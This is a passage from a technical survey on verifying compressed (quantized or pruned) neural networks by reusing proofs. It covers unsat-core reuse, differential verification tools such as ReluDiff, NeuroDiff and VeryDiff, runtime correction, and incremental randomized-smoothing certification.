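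In the 2026 journal version, Li and Li attribute the method's success to the "locality of conflicts", meaning that the contradictions often don't involve the redundant neurons and connections that compression targets. The core "2 off", for example, depends only on the output weights, so no change to the first layer can invalidate it.

### Rechecking a core by arithmetic

Step 2 normally requires an LP solver, but often a weighted sum is enough. Write the constraints of a core as Ax ≤ b, where x contains the inputs and neuron values and each entry xⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ. Choose a weight yᵢ ≥ 0 for each constraint and add them up. Every solution must satisfy

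$$(y^{\mathsf T}A)\,x\le y^{\mathsf T}b.$$

With c = yᵀA, the smallest value the left side can take within the limits is

$$\sum_{c_j>0}c_j\,l_j+\sum_{c_j<0}c_j\,u_j.$$

If this exceeds yᵀb, no solution exists. The test is valid wherever the weights y came from, so a verifier can take them from the original proof and recompute the sum with the compressed network's A and b.

For the core "2 on", three constraints are enough:

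$$\begin{aligned}
h_1-h_2+h_3&\le -0.1 &&\text{(the property fails)}\\
x_1+x_2-h_1&\le 0 &&\text{(output of neuron 1 is at least its input)}\\
-x_1-x_2+h_2&\le -0.5 &&\text{(neuron 2 is on)}
\end{aligned}$$

With weights of 1, they add up to h₃ ≤ −0.6, which is impossible because h₃ is at least 0. The contradiction has a slack of 0.6.

If quantization changes neuron 2 to 1.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ − 0.5, the left side of the sum becomes h₃ − 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂. Its minimum is −0.2, which is above −0.6, so the core is still contradictory, with a slack of 0.4.

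If both weights of neuron 1 instead rise from 1 to 1.5, the left side becomes h₃ + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which can be as low as −1, so the old constraint weights no longer prove a contradiction. The core is still valid, because changing the weight on the second constraint to 2/3 makes the left side h₁/3 + h₃, which is never negative. An LP solver would find these new constraint weights. It therefore makes sense to try the old constraint weights first, then the LP solver, and to search again only if both fail.

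The limits on the neuron values must be sound for the compressed network. Suppose the upper limit of z₂ rises from 1.5 to 1.7. The neuron can then output 1.7, but the upper edge of the old triangle allows at most 1.575 at that point. A sum that used the old edge could wrongly refute a case that contains a real counterexample. A neuron that was stable in the original network may also now cross zero, so the verifier can't reuse its old state. One pass of box propagation through the compressed network gives new limits for all the cores.

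### Verifiers that already store the weights

Some verifiers already produce such weights so that a separate program can check their results. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added this feature to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. Their proof is a tree with a vector of weights at each leaf. They write the network as equations rather than inequalities, so the weights can also be negative, but the principle is the same. The LP solver produces the vectors as it runs, and this increased verification time by 5.7% on average.

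The method was tested on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The checker confirmed all but 77 of more than 1.46 million leaves. The failures probably came from rounding errors in the verifier.

These proofs certify a fixed network. Using their vectors on a compressed network is the additional step derived above, and that step would also have to cover *lemmas*, which are tighter limits on neuron values that the verifier derived during verification. Each lemma must be rechecked on the compressed network before a leaf can use it.

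The proofs can also be very large because, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), their size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes how to remove lemmas that the final contradictions don't need. On ACAS Xu, this reduced the average proof from about 302,000 vectors to 53,000 and the checking time from 66 to 8 seconds. Verification took about 295 seconds, so rechecking a proof that still held would save nearly all of that time.

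Reusing a proof without minimizing it may not save time. On MNIST classifiers with seven layers of 250 neurons, checking a full proof took 1,633 seconds, longer than the 1,278 seconds of verification. Minimization cut the checking time to 266 seconds.

The method removes a lemma if the contradiction still holds with the looser original limit. Each removal uses up slack. In the worked example, removing one lemma reduces the slack from 2 to 1. After compression, a proof with fewer lemmas has fewer parts that can fail on the new weights, but the lost slack could have absorbed rounding errors. A tool designed for reuse should probably stop removing lemmas sooner.

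The weights also make it faster to find short cores. MUC-G4 removes unnecessary states from a path step by step, and each attempt requires another check. The verifier in *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) instead gets the core from the sum by leaving out any state the sum doesn't use. In the example, only the third constraint comes from a fixed state, so the core is "2 on", and no further LP run is necessary. Efficient shortening was still an open task in October 2025 for *Utilization of Activation Property for Efficient Incremental Neural Network Verification*, a project at the South Korean university POSTECH that plans to store contradictions in a database for use on similar networks.

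This doesn't guarantee a minimal core, because the LP solver might have returned a different sum that also uses "1 off". Still, PICID proved properties 2.3 to 5 times faster on average than Marabou, and over 99% of its proofs were valid. It once missed a counterexample that Marabou found, but its proof contained marked gaps where the error could be. A checker can also have errors, so *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) formally proves that the weighted-sum test is correct.

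### How many cores survive compression

*MUC-G4* measures *validity*, the share of a proof's cores that are also cores of the compressed network. Li and Li tested quantization on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden neurons each, using two safety properties. Validity was 100% in 17.4% of cases, between 95% and 100% in another 76.8%, and at least 90% in the remaining 5.8%.

For pruning, they trained eight small MNIST networks, from two layers of 10 neurons to twelve layers of 15, and removed 20% of the connections. Four images with ε = 0.1 gave 32 problems. Validity was much less consistent:

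| Share of cores still valid | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| 80–100% | 47.2% |
| 60–80% | 11.1% |
| 40–60% | 13.9% |
| 20–40% | 11.1% |
| 0–20% | 16.7% |

These shares fit 36 cases rather than 32, so the exact counts are uncertain.

*MUC-G4* attributes the difference to activation patterns, which quantization largely preserves and pruning can disturb. This is plausible because setting a weight to zero usually changes it more than rounding does. But the experiments tested quantization only on ACAS Xu and pruning only on MNIST, so differences between the networks and properties may account for part of the gap. Li and Li also don't state the number format, and a high-precision format would change the weights so little that most cores would stay valid.

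### How much time the cores save

On the quantized ACAS Xu networks, MUC-G4 was on average 14.1 times faster than the baseline and solved 34.2% of the previously undecided cases. When it didn't help, the compressed network usually had a counterexample, and little time was lost. On the pruned MNIST networks, MUC-G4 was on average 9.2 times faster and solved 19.0% of the previously undecided cases. On three problems it was much slower than the baseline because the old cores couldn't guide the new search.

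A few large speedups can dominate an average like this. If nine problems out of ten showed no gain and the tenth ran 132 times faster, the average speedup would also be 14.1. The comparison leaves out problems on which both methods ran out of time, and Li and Li don't report how long it took to extract the cores from the original network.

The baseline was their own combination of a SAT solver and an ordinary LP solver. They chose it so that the search strategies of existing verifiers wouldn't obscure the effect of the cores, and they acknowledge that its overall performance may be unsatisfactory as a result. If the baseline doesn't learn cores as it runs, part of the speedup comes from learning new cores during the run, not from reusing old ones.

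The speedups therefore can't be compared with those of FANC or IVAN, or used to predict the gain in a leading verifier. NeuralSAT, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), already learns from contradictions as it searches. In the tests by Isac and colleagues, it solved all 180 queries on the original ACAS Xu networks, while PICID solved 137 without parallel computation. Reusing old cores would save such a verifier only the work of finding them again, which may be much less than the work they saved the simple solver.

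## Bounding how far compression can move the outputs

A verifier that reuses templates, trees of cases or unsat cores from an old proof has to recheck each one on the compressed network. A bound on how far compression moves the outputs lets the verifier use the old proof as a whole. If the original and compressed outputs differ by at most δ throughout a region, every property that the original network satisfies there by a large enough margin also holds for the compressed one.

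The original proof can then come from any method, including an exact solver that ran for many hours or a method that can't handle quantized networks. The same bound also works for every property of the region, including those an engineer thinks of later. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, add that it is hard to specify what a network should do, but comparatively easy to state that a new network should behave like an old one. Comparing the two networks helps when trust in the original rests partly on testing and experience, which leave no proof to transfer.

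The bound has to cover the whole region. Average agreement on test images isn't enough, because someone can choose weights that work well until the network is quantized in a particular way, as Giacobbe and colleagues did in their tiny network.

### The margin rule

Let N be the original network and N′ the compressed one, and suppose that no score changes by more than δ for any input z in the region. If the original network has margin m for class y, then for every other class i

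$$N'(z)_y-N'(z)_i\ \ge\ \big(N(z)_y-\delta\big)-\big(N(z)_i+\delta\big)\ \ge\ m-2\delta.$$

Any margin above 2δ is therefore enough. Suppose the correct class scores 3.0 and the next-highest class scores 2.5, a margin of 0.5. With δ = 0.2, the correct score can fall to 2.8 and the other can rise to 2.7. A margin of at least 0.1 remains, so the robustness proof carries over.

With δ = 0.3, the first score could fall to 2.7 and the second could rise to 2.8, so the rule is inconclusive. The property may still hold. For example, if quantization raises both scores by 0.3, to 3.3 and 2.8, the margin stays at 0.5. The rule doesn't account for this because it bounds each score independently.

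Checking a property of a single output on the compressed network requires only δ. If a steering network must stay below 30 degrees and the old proof shows that it stays below 28, the compressed network is safe for any δ up to 2 degrees.

Applying the rule requires a value for the margin m. Abstract interpretation gives a lower bound on m without extra computation, because the bound comes from the last shape. If δ is known before the verifier runs, a complete verifier can prove the stronger property that m exceeds 2δ.

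### How errors grow from layer to layer

The simplest way to find δ is to follow the largest error through the network. Let hₖ and h′ₖ be the values that the two networks compute at layer k for the same input, and Wₖ and W′ₖ their weights. Before the ReLU, the values at layer k differ by

$$W'_k h'_{k-1}-W_k h_{k-1}=W'_k\,(h'_{k-1}-h_{k-1})+(W'_k-W_k)\,h_{k-1}.$$

The first term is the error from the previous layer, multiplied by the new weights. The second is the new error from the changed weights in this layer. Let eₖ be the largest difference at any neuron of layer k. Because a ReLU can't enlarge a difference,

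$$e_k\ \le\ \lVert W'_k\rVert\,e_{k-1}+\lVert W'_k-W_k\rVert\,\lVert h_{k-1}\rVert.$$

Here ‖h‖ is the largest absolute value in the layer, and ‖W‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron. If the biases change too, the right-hand side also includes the largest bias change.

Both networks receive the same input, so e₀ is 0. Suppose every layer has a norm of 2 and adds a new error of 0.01. The bound is 0.01 after the first layer, then grows to 0.03, 0.07, 0.15, 0.31, 0.63 and, after the seventh layer, 1.27. The seven new errors sum to 0.07, and the rest comes from amplification. The margin would have to exceed twice the final bound, or 2.54.

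Wider layers make the bound much larger. If a neuron has 200 incoming weights with an average size of 0.05, the norm is 10, and the same seven layers give a bound of about 11,000. The bound levels off as layers are added only if the norms are below 1. With a norm of 0.5, it stays below 0.02 however many layers there are.

Like the slack formula for a single rounded layer, the recursion assumes the worst case for every weight, so real errors grow far less. It also doesn't account for neurons that are off. In the toy network from the earlier sections, compression changed one weight from −5 to −6. For query A, whose inputs are at most 0.4, the recursion gives e₁ ≤ 0.4. If the two scores are 2h₃ + 0.5 and h₄, the last layer has a norm of 2, so e₂ ≤ 0.8. But x₄ is negative throughout query A in both the original and compressed networks, so h₄ is 0 in both and the scores don't change.

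### Tracking the difference neuron by neuron

A verifier could also analyse the two networks separately and subtract the results, but the resulting bounds are very loose. If a neuron computes 2.1x and its quantized version computes 2x, for x between −1 and 1, their outputs range from −2.1 to 2.1 and from −2 to 2. Subtracting these intervals gives a range of −4.1 to 4.1, although the true difference is 0.1x, which stays between −0.1 and 0.1.

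Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) demonstrated the problem in *ReluDiff* by using verifiers to try to prove that a network equals itself. They joined two identical copies into one network that outputs the difference between the copies' outputs, which is always 0. The verifier ReluVal timed out after several hours. DeepPoly, which is incomplete, couldn't prove the equality however long it ran.

Their own tool, ReluDiff, pairs each neuron with its counterpart in the other network and computes an interval for the difference of each pair. This approach is called *differential verification*. For neuron j, the difference before the ReLU is

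$$d_j=\sum_i \big(w'_{ij}\,d_i+(w'_{ij}-w_{ij})\,h_i\big),$$

where dᵢ is the difference at neuron i of the previous layer and hᵢ is that neuron's value in the original network. This is the recursion again, but with a separate interval for each neuron and with the signs intact.

In Paulsen and colleagues' worked example, one neuron computes 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂, and rounding the weights to whole numbers changes this to 2x₁ − 2x₂. The rounded result is larger by 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, which lies between 0.5 and 1.1 when x₁ is between 4 and 6 and x₂ is between 1 and 5.

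At a ReLU, each neuron of the pair can be on, off or unstable, so there are nine combinations. If both are off, the difference becomes 0, which is how the method gets query A exactly right. If both are on, the difference stays the same. If both are unstable, the difference lies between 0 and its previous value, so a range of 0.5 to 1.1 becomes 0 to 1.1. At the output of this small network, ReluDiff bounds the difference between −0.53 and 6.81, whereas analyzing the two networks separately gives bounds of −25.76 and 22.93.

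When the bound is still too loose, ReluDiff splits the input region and recomputes the bound on each part. It splits along the input that most affects the difference between the networks' outputs, which may not be the input that most affects the outputs themselves.

The experiments covered 49 networks: the 45 ACAS Xu networks, three MNIST classifiers and one that recognises a person's activity from smartphone sensors. Paulsen and colleagues reduced the weights from 32-bit to 16-bit floating point and tried to prove 842 bounds. ReluDiff proved 745 of them, while neither of the other verifiers proved more than 413. For one ACAS Xu property, ReluDiff finished 42 networks in 47 seconds, compared with more than six hours for ReluVal. On the largest classifier, which has four layers of 1,024 neurons, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 bounds within half an hour each when every pixel could change by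 3 of 255 grey levels.

These bounds cover only the target class's score. The margin rule also uses the scores of the other classes, so a robustness proof would require further runs or a bound on every output at once.

### Keeping the link to the input

ReluDiff loses precision at unstable neurons because it replaces a formula in the inputs with a fixed interval. Its analysis of later layers then can't account for two differences that depend on the same input and partly cancel. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) keeps more information about how the differences depend on the inputs.

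Let Δ be the difference before the ReLU, between l < 0 and u > 0, and let z be the difference after it. Since z always lies between 0 and Δ, it satisfies

$$\frac{l\,(u-\Delta)}{u-l}\ \le\ z\ \le\ \frac{u\,(\Delta-l)}{u-l}.$$

If Δ runs from −0.1 to 0.3, a fixed interval allows any z from −0.1 to 0.3 for every input. The sloping limits allow only −0.075 to 0.075 where Δ is 0, and 0 to 0.3 where Δ is 0.3. NeuroDiff uses such sloping limits. For some unstable neurons, mostly in early layers, it also introduces a new symbol for the difference after the ReLU, much as a zonotope adds a noise symbol, so that errors can cancel later.

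For a small network whose weights were rounded to whole numbers, analyzing the original and rounded networks separately bounded the difference in their outputs between −21.83 and 21.12. ReluDiff narrowed this range to between −3.11 and 2.56. Using sloping limits narrowed it to between −1.97 and 1.42, and adding one symbol narrowed it to between −1.65 and 1.18.

NeuroDiff used the same networks and 16-bit weights as ReluDiff. ACAS Xu scores range from −0.5 to 0.5, and Paulsen and Wang considered the earlier target of 0.05 too loose, so they also tried to prove that the outputs differed by less than 0.01. NeuroDiff succeeded in 138 of 143 tasks, compared with 91 for an improved version of ReluDiff. For one property, the time for 42 networks fell from 3.8 hours to 14 seconds.

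On the largest MNIST classifier, a single pass without splitting gave these average bounds:

| Change allowed per pixel (of 255) | ReluDiff, improved | NeuroDiff | Margin needed with NeuroDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 2.29 | 0.79 | 1.58 |
| 8 | 3.80 | 1.30 | 2.60 |

The last column is twice the NeuroDiff bound, assuming the same bound holds for every score. A larger region makes the margin rule harder to satisfy, because the bound on the difference grows and the original margin shrinks. Paulsen and Wang don't report the original margins, so these results don't show how many robustness proofs would have carried over.

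The bounds are also large for such mild compression. Rounding a weight to 16-bit floating point normally changes it by less than a thousandth of its size, so most of the 1.30 is probably imprecision in the analysis rather than real movement of the scores. Splitting the region would reduce this imprecision but require more passes.

### Rounded activations and removed neurons

ReluDiff and NeuroDiff compare two ordinary ReLU networks, so they cover weight-only quantization. *QEBVerif* also covers networks that round and clamp the values between layers. It adds each neuron's rounding error to the difference interval. Because of the clamp, a quantized neuron has six possible patterns instead of three, so each pair of original and quantized neurons has 18 combinations.

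Quantizing activations as well as weights can move the output further than quantizing weights alone. In a small worked example with 4-bit weights and activations and a region containing nine quantized inputs, the output moves by at most 0.044 when only the weights are quantized, and by up to 0.067 when the activations are quantized too. A margin based on the weight-only bound could therefore be too small.

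If the interval analysis can't prove the required bound, QEBVerif encodes both networks exactly as a *mixed-integer linear program*, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It adds the difference intervals as constraints to help the solver rule out impossible combinations. This second stage makes the method complete. The tests used ACAS Xu and MNIST networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons, and 4 to 10 bits for weights and activations. The difference analysis alone proved many more bounds than analyzing the two networks separately, and its intervals became tighter with more bits. The exact stage settled many of the remaining cases. Debbas and colleagues handle the same rounding and clamping with zonotopes.

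If pruning removes whole neurons, *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) fills the gaps with constant zeros, which also keeps templates usable. Paulsen and Wang had already described removing a neuron by setting its incoming weights to zero, and Teuber and colleagues fill the smaller layer with zero rows, although *SimCert* presents its method as an advance on earlier differential verifiers. The newer part of *SimCert* is a statistical bound on the difference, which holds for a stated share of the inputs, not for all of them. Such a bound can't be used with the margin rule to prove robustness, because the exceptions may be the inputs an attacker would choose.

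### Requiring the same class only where the original is confident

A developer may care only that both networks assign the same class to each input, which is called *Top-1 equivalence*. Teuber and colleagues prove that deciding it is coNP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as ordinary verification. Where the original network is already proved robust, checking equivalence is the same task as verifying the compressed network. If the original classifies every input in a region as "7", the two networks agree there exactly when the compressed one does the same.

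VeryDiff pushes three zonotopes through the layers together, one for each network and one for the difference between them. The zonotopes share noise symbols, so common variation cancels. This helped greatly in bounding score differences. On pruned MNIST networks, VeryDiff proved 352 bounds, while the general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN proved 175. In a separate comparison on MNIST, VeryDiff proved 457 bounds to NeuroDiff's 410 and was typically 4.5 times faster. α,β-CROWN was better at finding counterexamples on MNIST.

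For Top-1 equivalence, however, the difference zonotope only made verification slower. This is because Top-1 equivalence sets no minimum for the original network's margin. The verifier must therefore allow for inputs at which that network scores one class barely above another, so m in the margin rule is 0. The compressed network is then certain to agree only if the gap between the two scores never shrinks, and a difference interval almost always includes some shrinkage. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limit applies to differential verification with any kind of shape.

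They get round it by asking for agreement only where the original network is confident. Many classifiers turn their scores into confidences with the *softmax* function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. If class y has a confidence of at least p, every other class has at most 1 − p. The ratio of the two exponentials is then at least p/(1 − p), so

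$$N(z)_y-N(z)_i\ \ge\ \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A confidence of 90% guarantees a gap of 2.2, and 99% guarantees 4.6. By the margin rule, a δ below 1.1 therefore proves that both networks agree wherever the original is at least 90% confident. The proof can cover a region much larger than the surroundings of a single image, because the confidence condition excludes inputs near the original's decision boundaries, where pruning nearly always changes some answers.

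Teuber and colleagues tested this on networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. These networks must run in real time, so pruning is attractive. The compressed versions were pruned and trained further. VeryDiff proved 77 queries and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the queries both solved, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times faster. Some of the guarantees are very weak, though. For three of the networks, both tools could prove agreement only at a confidence of 99.99999%, which requires a gap of about 16 between the scores.

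### Proving robustness with a difference bound

Ugare and colleagues object that bounds on output differences cannot directly prove that the compressed network is robust. This is true of a bound on its own, since with δ = 0.1 the network may or may not be robust if the original margin is unknown. When the margin is known, the bound can prove robustness, but less precisely than a direct analysis could.

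Part of the loss comes from treating the scores separately. The verifier can avoid this by bounding the change in the gap between them. It subtracts the rival's last-layer weights from those of the correct class in both networks, then tracks how much this single output differs between them. In the example where both scores rise by 0.3, the gap doesn't change, so the margin stays at 0.5.

The rule also combines the smallest margin in the region with the largest difference, even if they occur at different inputs. Suppose that in one half of a region the margin is 0.5 and the scores move by at most 0.05, while in the other half the margin is 3 and they move by up to 0.3. Over the whole region, the rule fails because 0.5 is less than twice 0.3, or 0.6. It succeeds on each half separately, since 0.5 exceeds 0.1 and 3 exceeds 0.6.

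VeryDiff's existing method could give a tighter result by using the old margin and the difference bound together. Its last step is a linear program that maximizes a rival class's lead over class y in the compressed network, subject to the original network's margin for y being at least t. In the experiments, t came from the confidence threshold. If an old robustness proof guarantees a margin of m throughout the region, setting t to m excludes no real input, so a maximum of zero or less would prove that the compressed network never scores the rival above y. This test is at least as precise as applying the 2δ rule to the same difference zonotope.

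The remaining loss is harder to avoid because m and δ both come from approximate analyses, and their errors add up. In the worst case, a compressed network with a comfortable margin fails the test because the verifier underestimated the original network's margin and overestimated the change in outputs.

A difference bound also does not always save work. VeryDiff computes three zonotopes per layer, whereas verifying the compressed network directly takes one. The old proof could supply the zonotope for the original network, since the values hᵢ in the recursion belong to that network, but the verifier would still have to compute the one for the difference. Running DeepZ again is therefore simpler for a single query that DeepZ can prove. The difference bound is more attractive if a complete verifier took hours to establish the original margin, or if one bound can serve many properties.

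### Correcting disagreements at run time

All these methods need a margin from the original network. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, use the compressed network's margin instead, which the device can read off the scores it computes for each input. For each class c, they compute the largest lead with which the quantized network can choose c when the original would choose something else:

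$$d_c=\max_x\Big(N'(x)_c-\max_{i\neq c}N'(x)_i\Big)\quad\text{where } N' \text{ chooses } c \text{ and } N \text{ does not.}$$

The maximum is taken over every possible input, not just inputs near particular images. If the quantized network predicts class c with a lead greater than d_c, the original network must also predict c.

The margin rule also applies from the quantized network back to the original. If the original scores some class i above c and no score moves by more than δ, the quantized network can't score c more than 2δ above i. So d_c is at most 2δ, and it can be much smaller because it depends only on actual disagreements between the networks.

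Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compute the bound using a mixed-integer program that contains both networks. Encoding the steps of an 8-bit neuron exactly would take eight yes/no variables, so they enclose the steps in a band that extends half a step above and below the unrounded value. They also add an interval for the difference at each pair of neurons, as in differential verification. On a network that predicts credit defaults, with 16-bit quantization, these intervals alone reduced the average bound from 5.54 to 0.23 with the same 90-minute time limit. The solver's bounds are sound even when it runs out of time.

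They then measured how many test inputs had a lead above the bound. The table gives the average over twelve combinations of dataset, network and rounding range, and the results for one MNIST network with two layers of 50 neurons:

| | 8 bits | 12 bits | 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed to agree, average | 54.7% | 90.4% | 99.2% |
| Guaranteed to agree, MNIST network | 14.0% | 91.0% | 99.4% |
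| Actually agree, MNIST network | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

With 8 bits, the MNIST network agreed with the original on nearly all test images, but the bound could guarantee this for only one in seven, because it has to cover every possible input and most of those look nothing like a digit. Training the network with quantization in mind raised the average share guaranteed at 8 bits to 74.7%, though this average is over a different set of combinations.

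When the lead is too small, the device runs a more precise version of the network. Suppose the bounds for some class are 10 with 8 bits, 5 with 12 bits and 1 with 16 bits, and the 8-bit network predicts that class with a lead of 2. The device skips the 12-bit version, whose bound is also above 2, and runs the 16-bit version. If no quantized version has a large enough lead, the device runs the original network.

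The corrected system therefore gives the original's answer on every input. Any proof about the original's classifications also holds for the corrected system, even if its margin is barely above zero, provided that the device's roundoff doesn't change the answer. When it started from 8 bits, the system needed 4.3 times less multiplication work than the original on average, but about twice as much as the plain 8-bit network. Starting from 12 bits was better on the MNIST network, because the 8-bit run was usually wasted.

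Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also simulated 10,000 encounters between two aircraft, using small networks trained to imitate ACAS Xu. With uncorrected 8-bit networks, the aircraft's path deviated by an average of 72,000 feet (nearly 14 miles) from its path with the original networks. With correction, it followed the original path exactly, using about a sixth of the original multiplication work.

Correction saves computation but not memory, since the device has to store the original network and all the quantized versions. The method is also limited to small networks for now. The largest networks tested had either two hidden layers of 50 neurons or two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer.

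For devices without room for the original, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen suggest using several low-precision networks, each quantized from a separately trained one. The device tries them in turn until one has a large enough lead, and warns the user if none does. On one income-prediction network, this covered every test input with 12 bits and almost no additional overhead. But a large lead in the second network guarantees agreement only with the network it was quantized from. A robustness proof for the first original doesn't cover the second network's answer, so each original would need its own proof.

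## Carrying over statistical certificates

Most of the networks in the earlier sections have fewer than 10,000 neurons. Statistical certificates, which have a small, stated probability of being wrong, can cover much larger networks because a verifier can get them by running the network many times on random inputs and counting the answers, without propagating a shape through the layers.

### Randomized smoothing

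The best-known certificate of this kind comes from *randomized smoothing*, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave it in 2019. Smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into a *smoothed classifier*, which makes many copies of an image and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy. It then runs the ordinary classifier on all the copies and answers with the most frequent class.

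Suppose the ordinary classifier answers c on a noisy copy with probability at least p, where p is above one half. The smoothed classifier then answers c for every image within the distance

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, because 95% of the distribution lies below 1.645. The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

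The formula holds because moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the move is small, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so class c can't lose much of its share. It loses most when the classifier predicts c on one side of a flat boundary and the image moves straight towards that boundary. The boundary is then σΦ⁻¹(p) from where the image started, and the share of c drops to one half when the image reaches it.

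With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.95, the radius is 0.82. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, so an attacker could reach this radius by changing one value by 0.82 or every value by 0.015.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so the verifier estimates it. It guesses the class c from a few noisy copies of the input, then counts how often the network predicts c on n more. A standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, converts this count into a lower bound on p that is wrong with probability at most α. If the bound is not above one half, the verifier abstains.

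Certifying a large radius takes many samples. Even if the network classifies all n copies as c, the lower bound on p is only α^(1/n). With α = 0.001, the largest certifiable radius is 2.5σ with 1,000 samples (p ≥ 0.993) and 3.8σ with 100,000 (p ≥ 0.99993).

### Subtracting the disagreement

*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) carries these certificates over to compressed networks. Its method, IRS, estimates an upper bound ζ on the probability that the original and compressed networks disagree on a noisy copy of an image.

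If the compressed network doesn't answer c on some copy, then either the original didn't answer c, or the two networks disagreed. The first happens with probability at most 1 − p and the second with probability at most ζ. The compressed network therefore answers c with probability at least p − ζ, and as long as this is above one half, its smoothed version has a certified radius of

$$R'=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p-\zeta).$$

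In the example, ζ = 0.02 lowers 0.95 to 0.93 and the radius from 0.82 to 0.74. With ζ = 0.09, the radius would be 0.54. As with the margin rule for output differences, the old certificate needs slack. The subtraction is also conservative, because it counts every disagreement as a loss for c, even though the original network may have been wrong.

IRS uses only the networks' outputs, so it doesn't matter how the compression changed the weights or whether the compressed network runs in floating-point or integer arithmetic.

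### Why a small ζ takes few samples

IRS is less simple than estimating p directly for the compressed network, but it saves time because it estimates the disagreement rate, which is usually close to 0. A probability near 0 or 1 takes far fewer samples to estimate than one near the middle. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues calculate that for a target error of 0.5% and 99% confidence, estimation takes 216,900 samples if the true value is 0.5, but only 41,500 if it is 0.05. Disagreement rates are usually even smaller. With 1,000 samples per image, the average ζ was between 0.006 and 0.01 for int8 networks. The true rates may be lower, since 1,000 samples give a bound of roughly 0.007 at α = 0.001 even with zero disagreements.

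Suppose both networks answer c on 70% of an image's noisy copies. The stored bound from 100,000 samples of the original is about 0.696. If the compressed network disagrees with the original on 2 of 1,000 copies, ζ is about 0.011, so p − ζ is 0.684 and the radius is 0.24 for σ = 0.5. Estimating p directly from 1,000 samples gives a bound of only about 0.66 and a radius of 0.20. The direct method would need about 7,000 samples to match IRS.

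When p is close to 1, this advantage disappears. If all 1,000 copies are classified as c, the direct bound is 0.994, while the transferred bound is at most 0.993. IRS therefore switches to ordinary estimation when the stored p exceeds a threshold of 0.99 for the CIFAR-10 networks and 0.995 for ImageNet.

### Reusing the noise

To count disagreements, the verifier needs both networks' predictions on the same noisy copies. IRS stores the original network's predictions together with the random seeds that produced the noise. It can then regenerate the noise, run only the compressed network and compare the predictions. This takes half as long as using fresh noise, which would require running both networks. The stored data took less than 2 MB for the largest benchmark.

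The estimates of p and ζ then use the same noise, so they are not independent. The guarantee does not require independence, because the transferred certificate can be wrong only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong. The probability of that is at most the sum of the two failure probabilities, whether or not the errors are related. If each failure probability is 0.001, the certificate is wrong with probability at most 0.002.

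This limit applies to one image and one compressed network. Over 500 images, it allows one wrong certificate on average. If ten compressed versions share a stored bound for an image, the chance that any of the ten certificates is wrong is at most 0.001 + 10 × 0.001 = 0.011. An error in the stored bound can affect all ten. Templates don't have this weakness, because the verifier proves them again on each compressed network.

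### Speedups, and where they end

Ugare, Suresh and colleagues tested residual networks, a common type of deep convolutional network. They used ResNet-20 and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. All were trained on noisy images. The compressed versions either used float16, bfloat16 (another 16-bit format) or int8, or had the smallest 5%, 10% or 20% of their weights removed.

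In one test, with 100,000 samples for the original network, σ = 1 and 500 images, IRS certified the int8 version of ResNet-110 in 0.71 hours. Certification from scratch took 2.91 hours to reach the same average radius, so IRS was 4.1 times faster. The gain on ImageNet was much smaller, with IRS taking 40.6 hours instead of 53.9 for an average radius of 0.90.

The broader comparison used 10,000 samples for the original network. Some of the average speedups were:

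| Network | σ | float16 | 5% pruned | 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.04 |
| | 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.83 | 1.60 | 1.23 |
| | 1.0 | 3.02 | 2.70 | 2.25 | 1.63 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| | 1.0 | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| | 2.0 | 2.04 | 1.87 | 1.54 | 1.01 |

Results for int8 on CIFAR-10 were similar to those for float16, with speedups from 1.29 to 2.65.

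Pruning 20% of the weights made IRS slower than certifying from scratch in two of three cases on ImageNet. The average ζ there was 0.07 to 0.09, compared with 0.006 for int8, and subtracting that much from p reduces the certified radius by more than the saved samples can make up for.

IRS gives larger speedups with more noise because noise lowers p. For ResNet-110, fewer than 35% of the p values were below 0.95 with σ = 0.25, but nearly 75% were with σ = 1. However, noise also makes the classifier less accurate, so the largest speedups come with the least accurate classifiers. The smoothed ResNet-110 classified 76.6% of the test images correctly with σ = 0.25 and only 55.6% with σ = 1.

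Since p − ζ is always below the original p, a developer who can draw many samples should estimate p directly. On ResNet-20 with σ = 1, IRS was faster when it used at most 70% as many samples as the original certification. At 75%, the direct method reached a larger average radius than IRS could.

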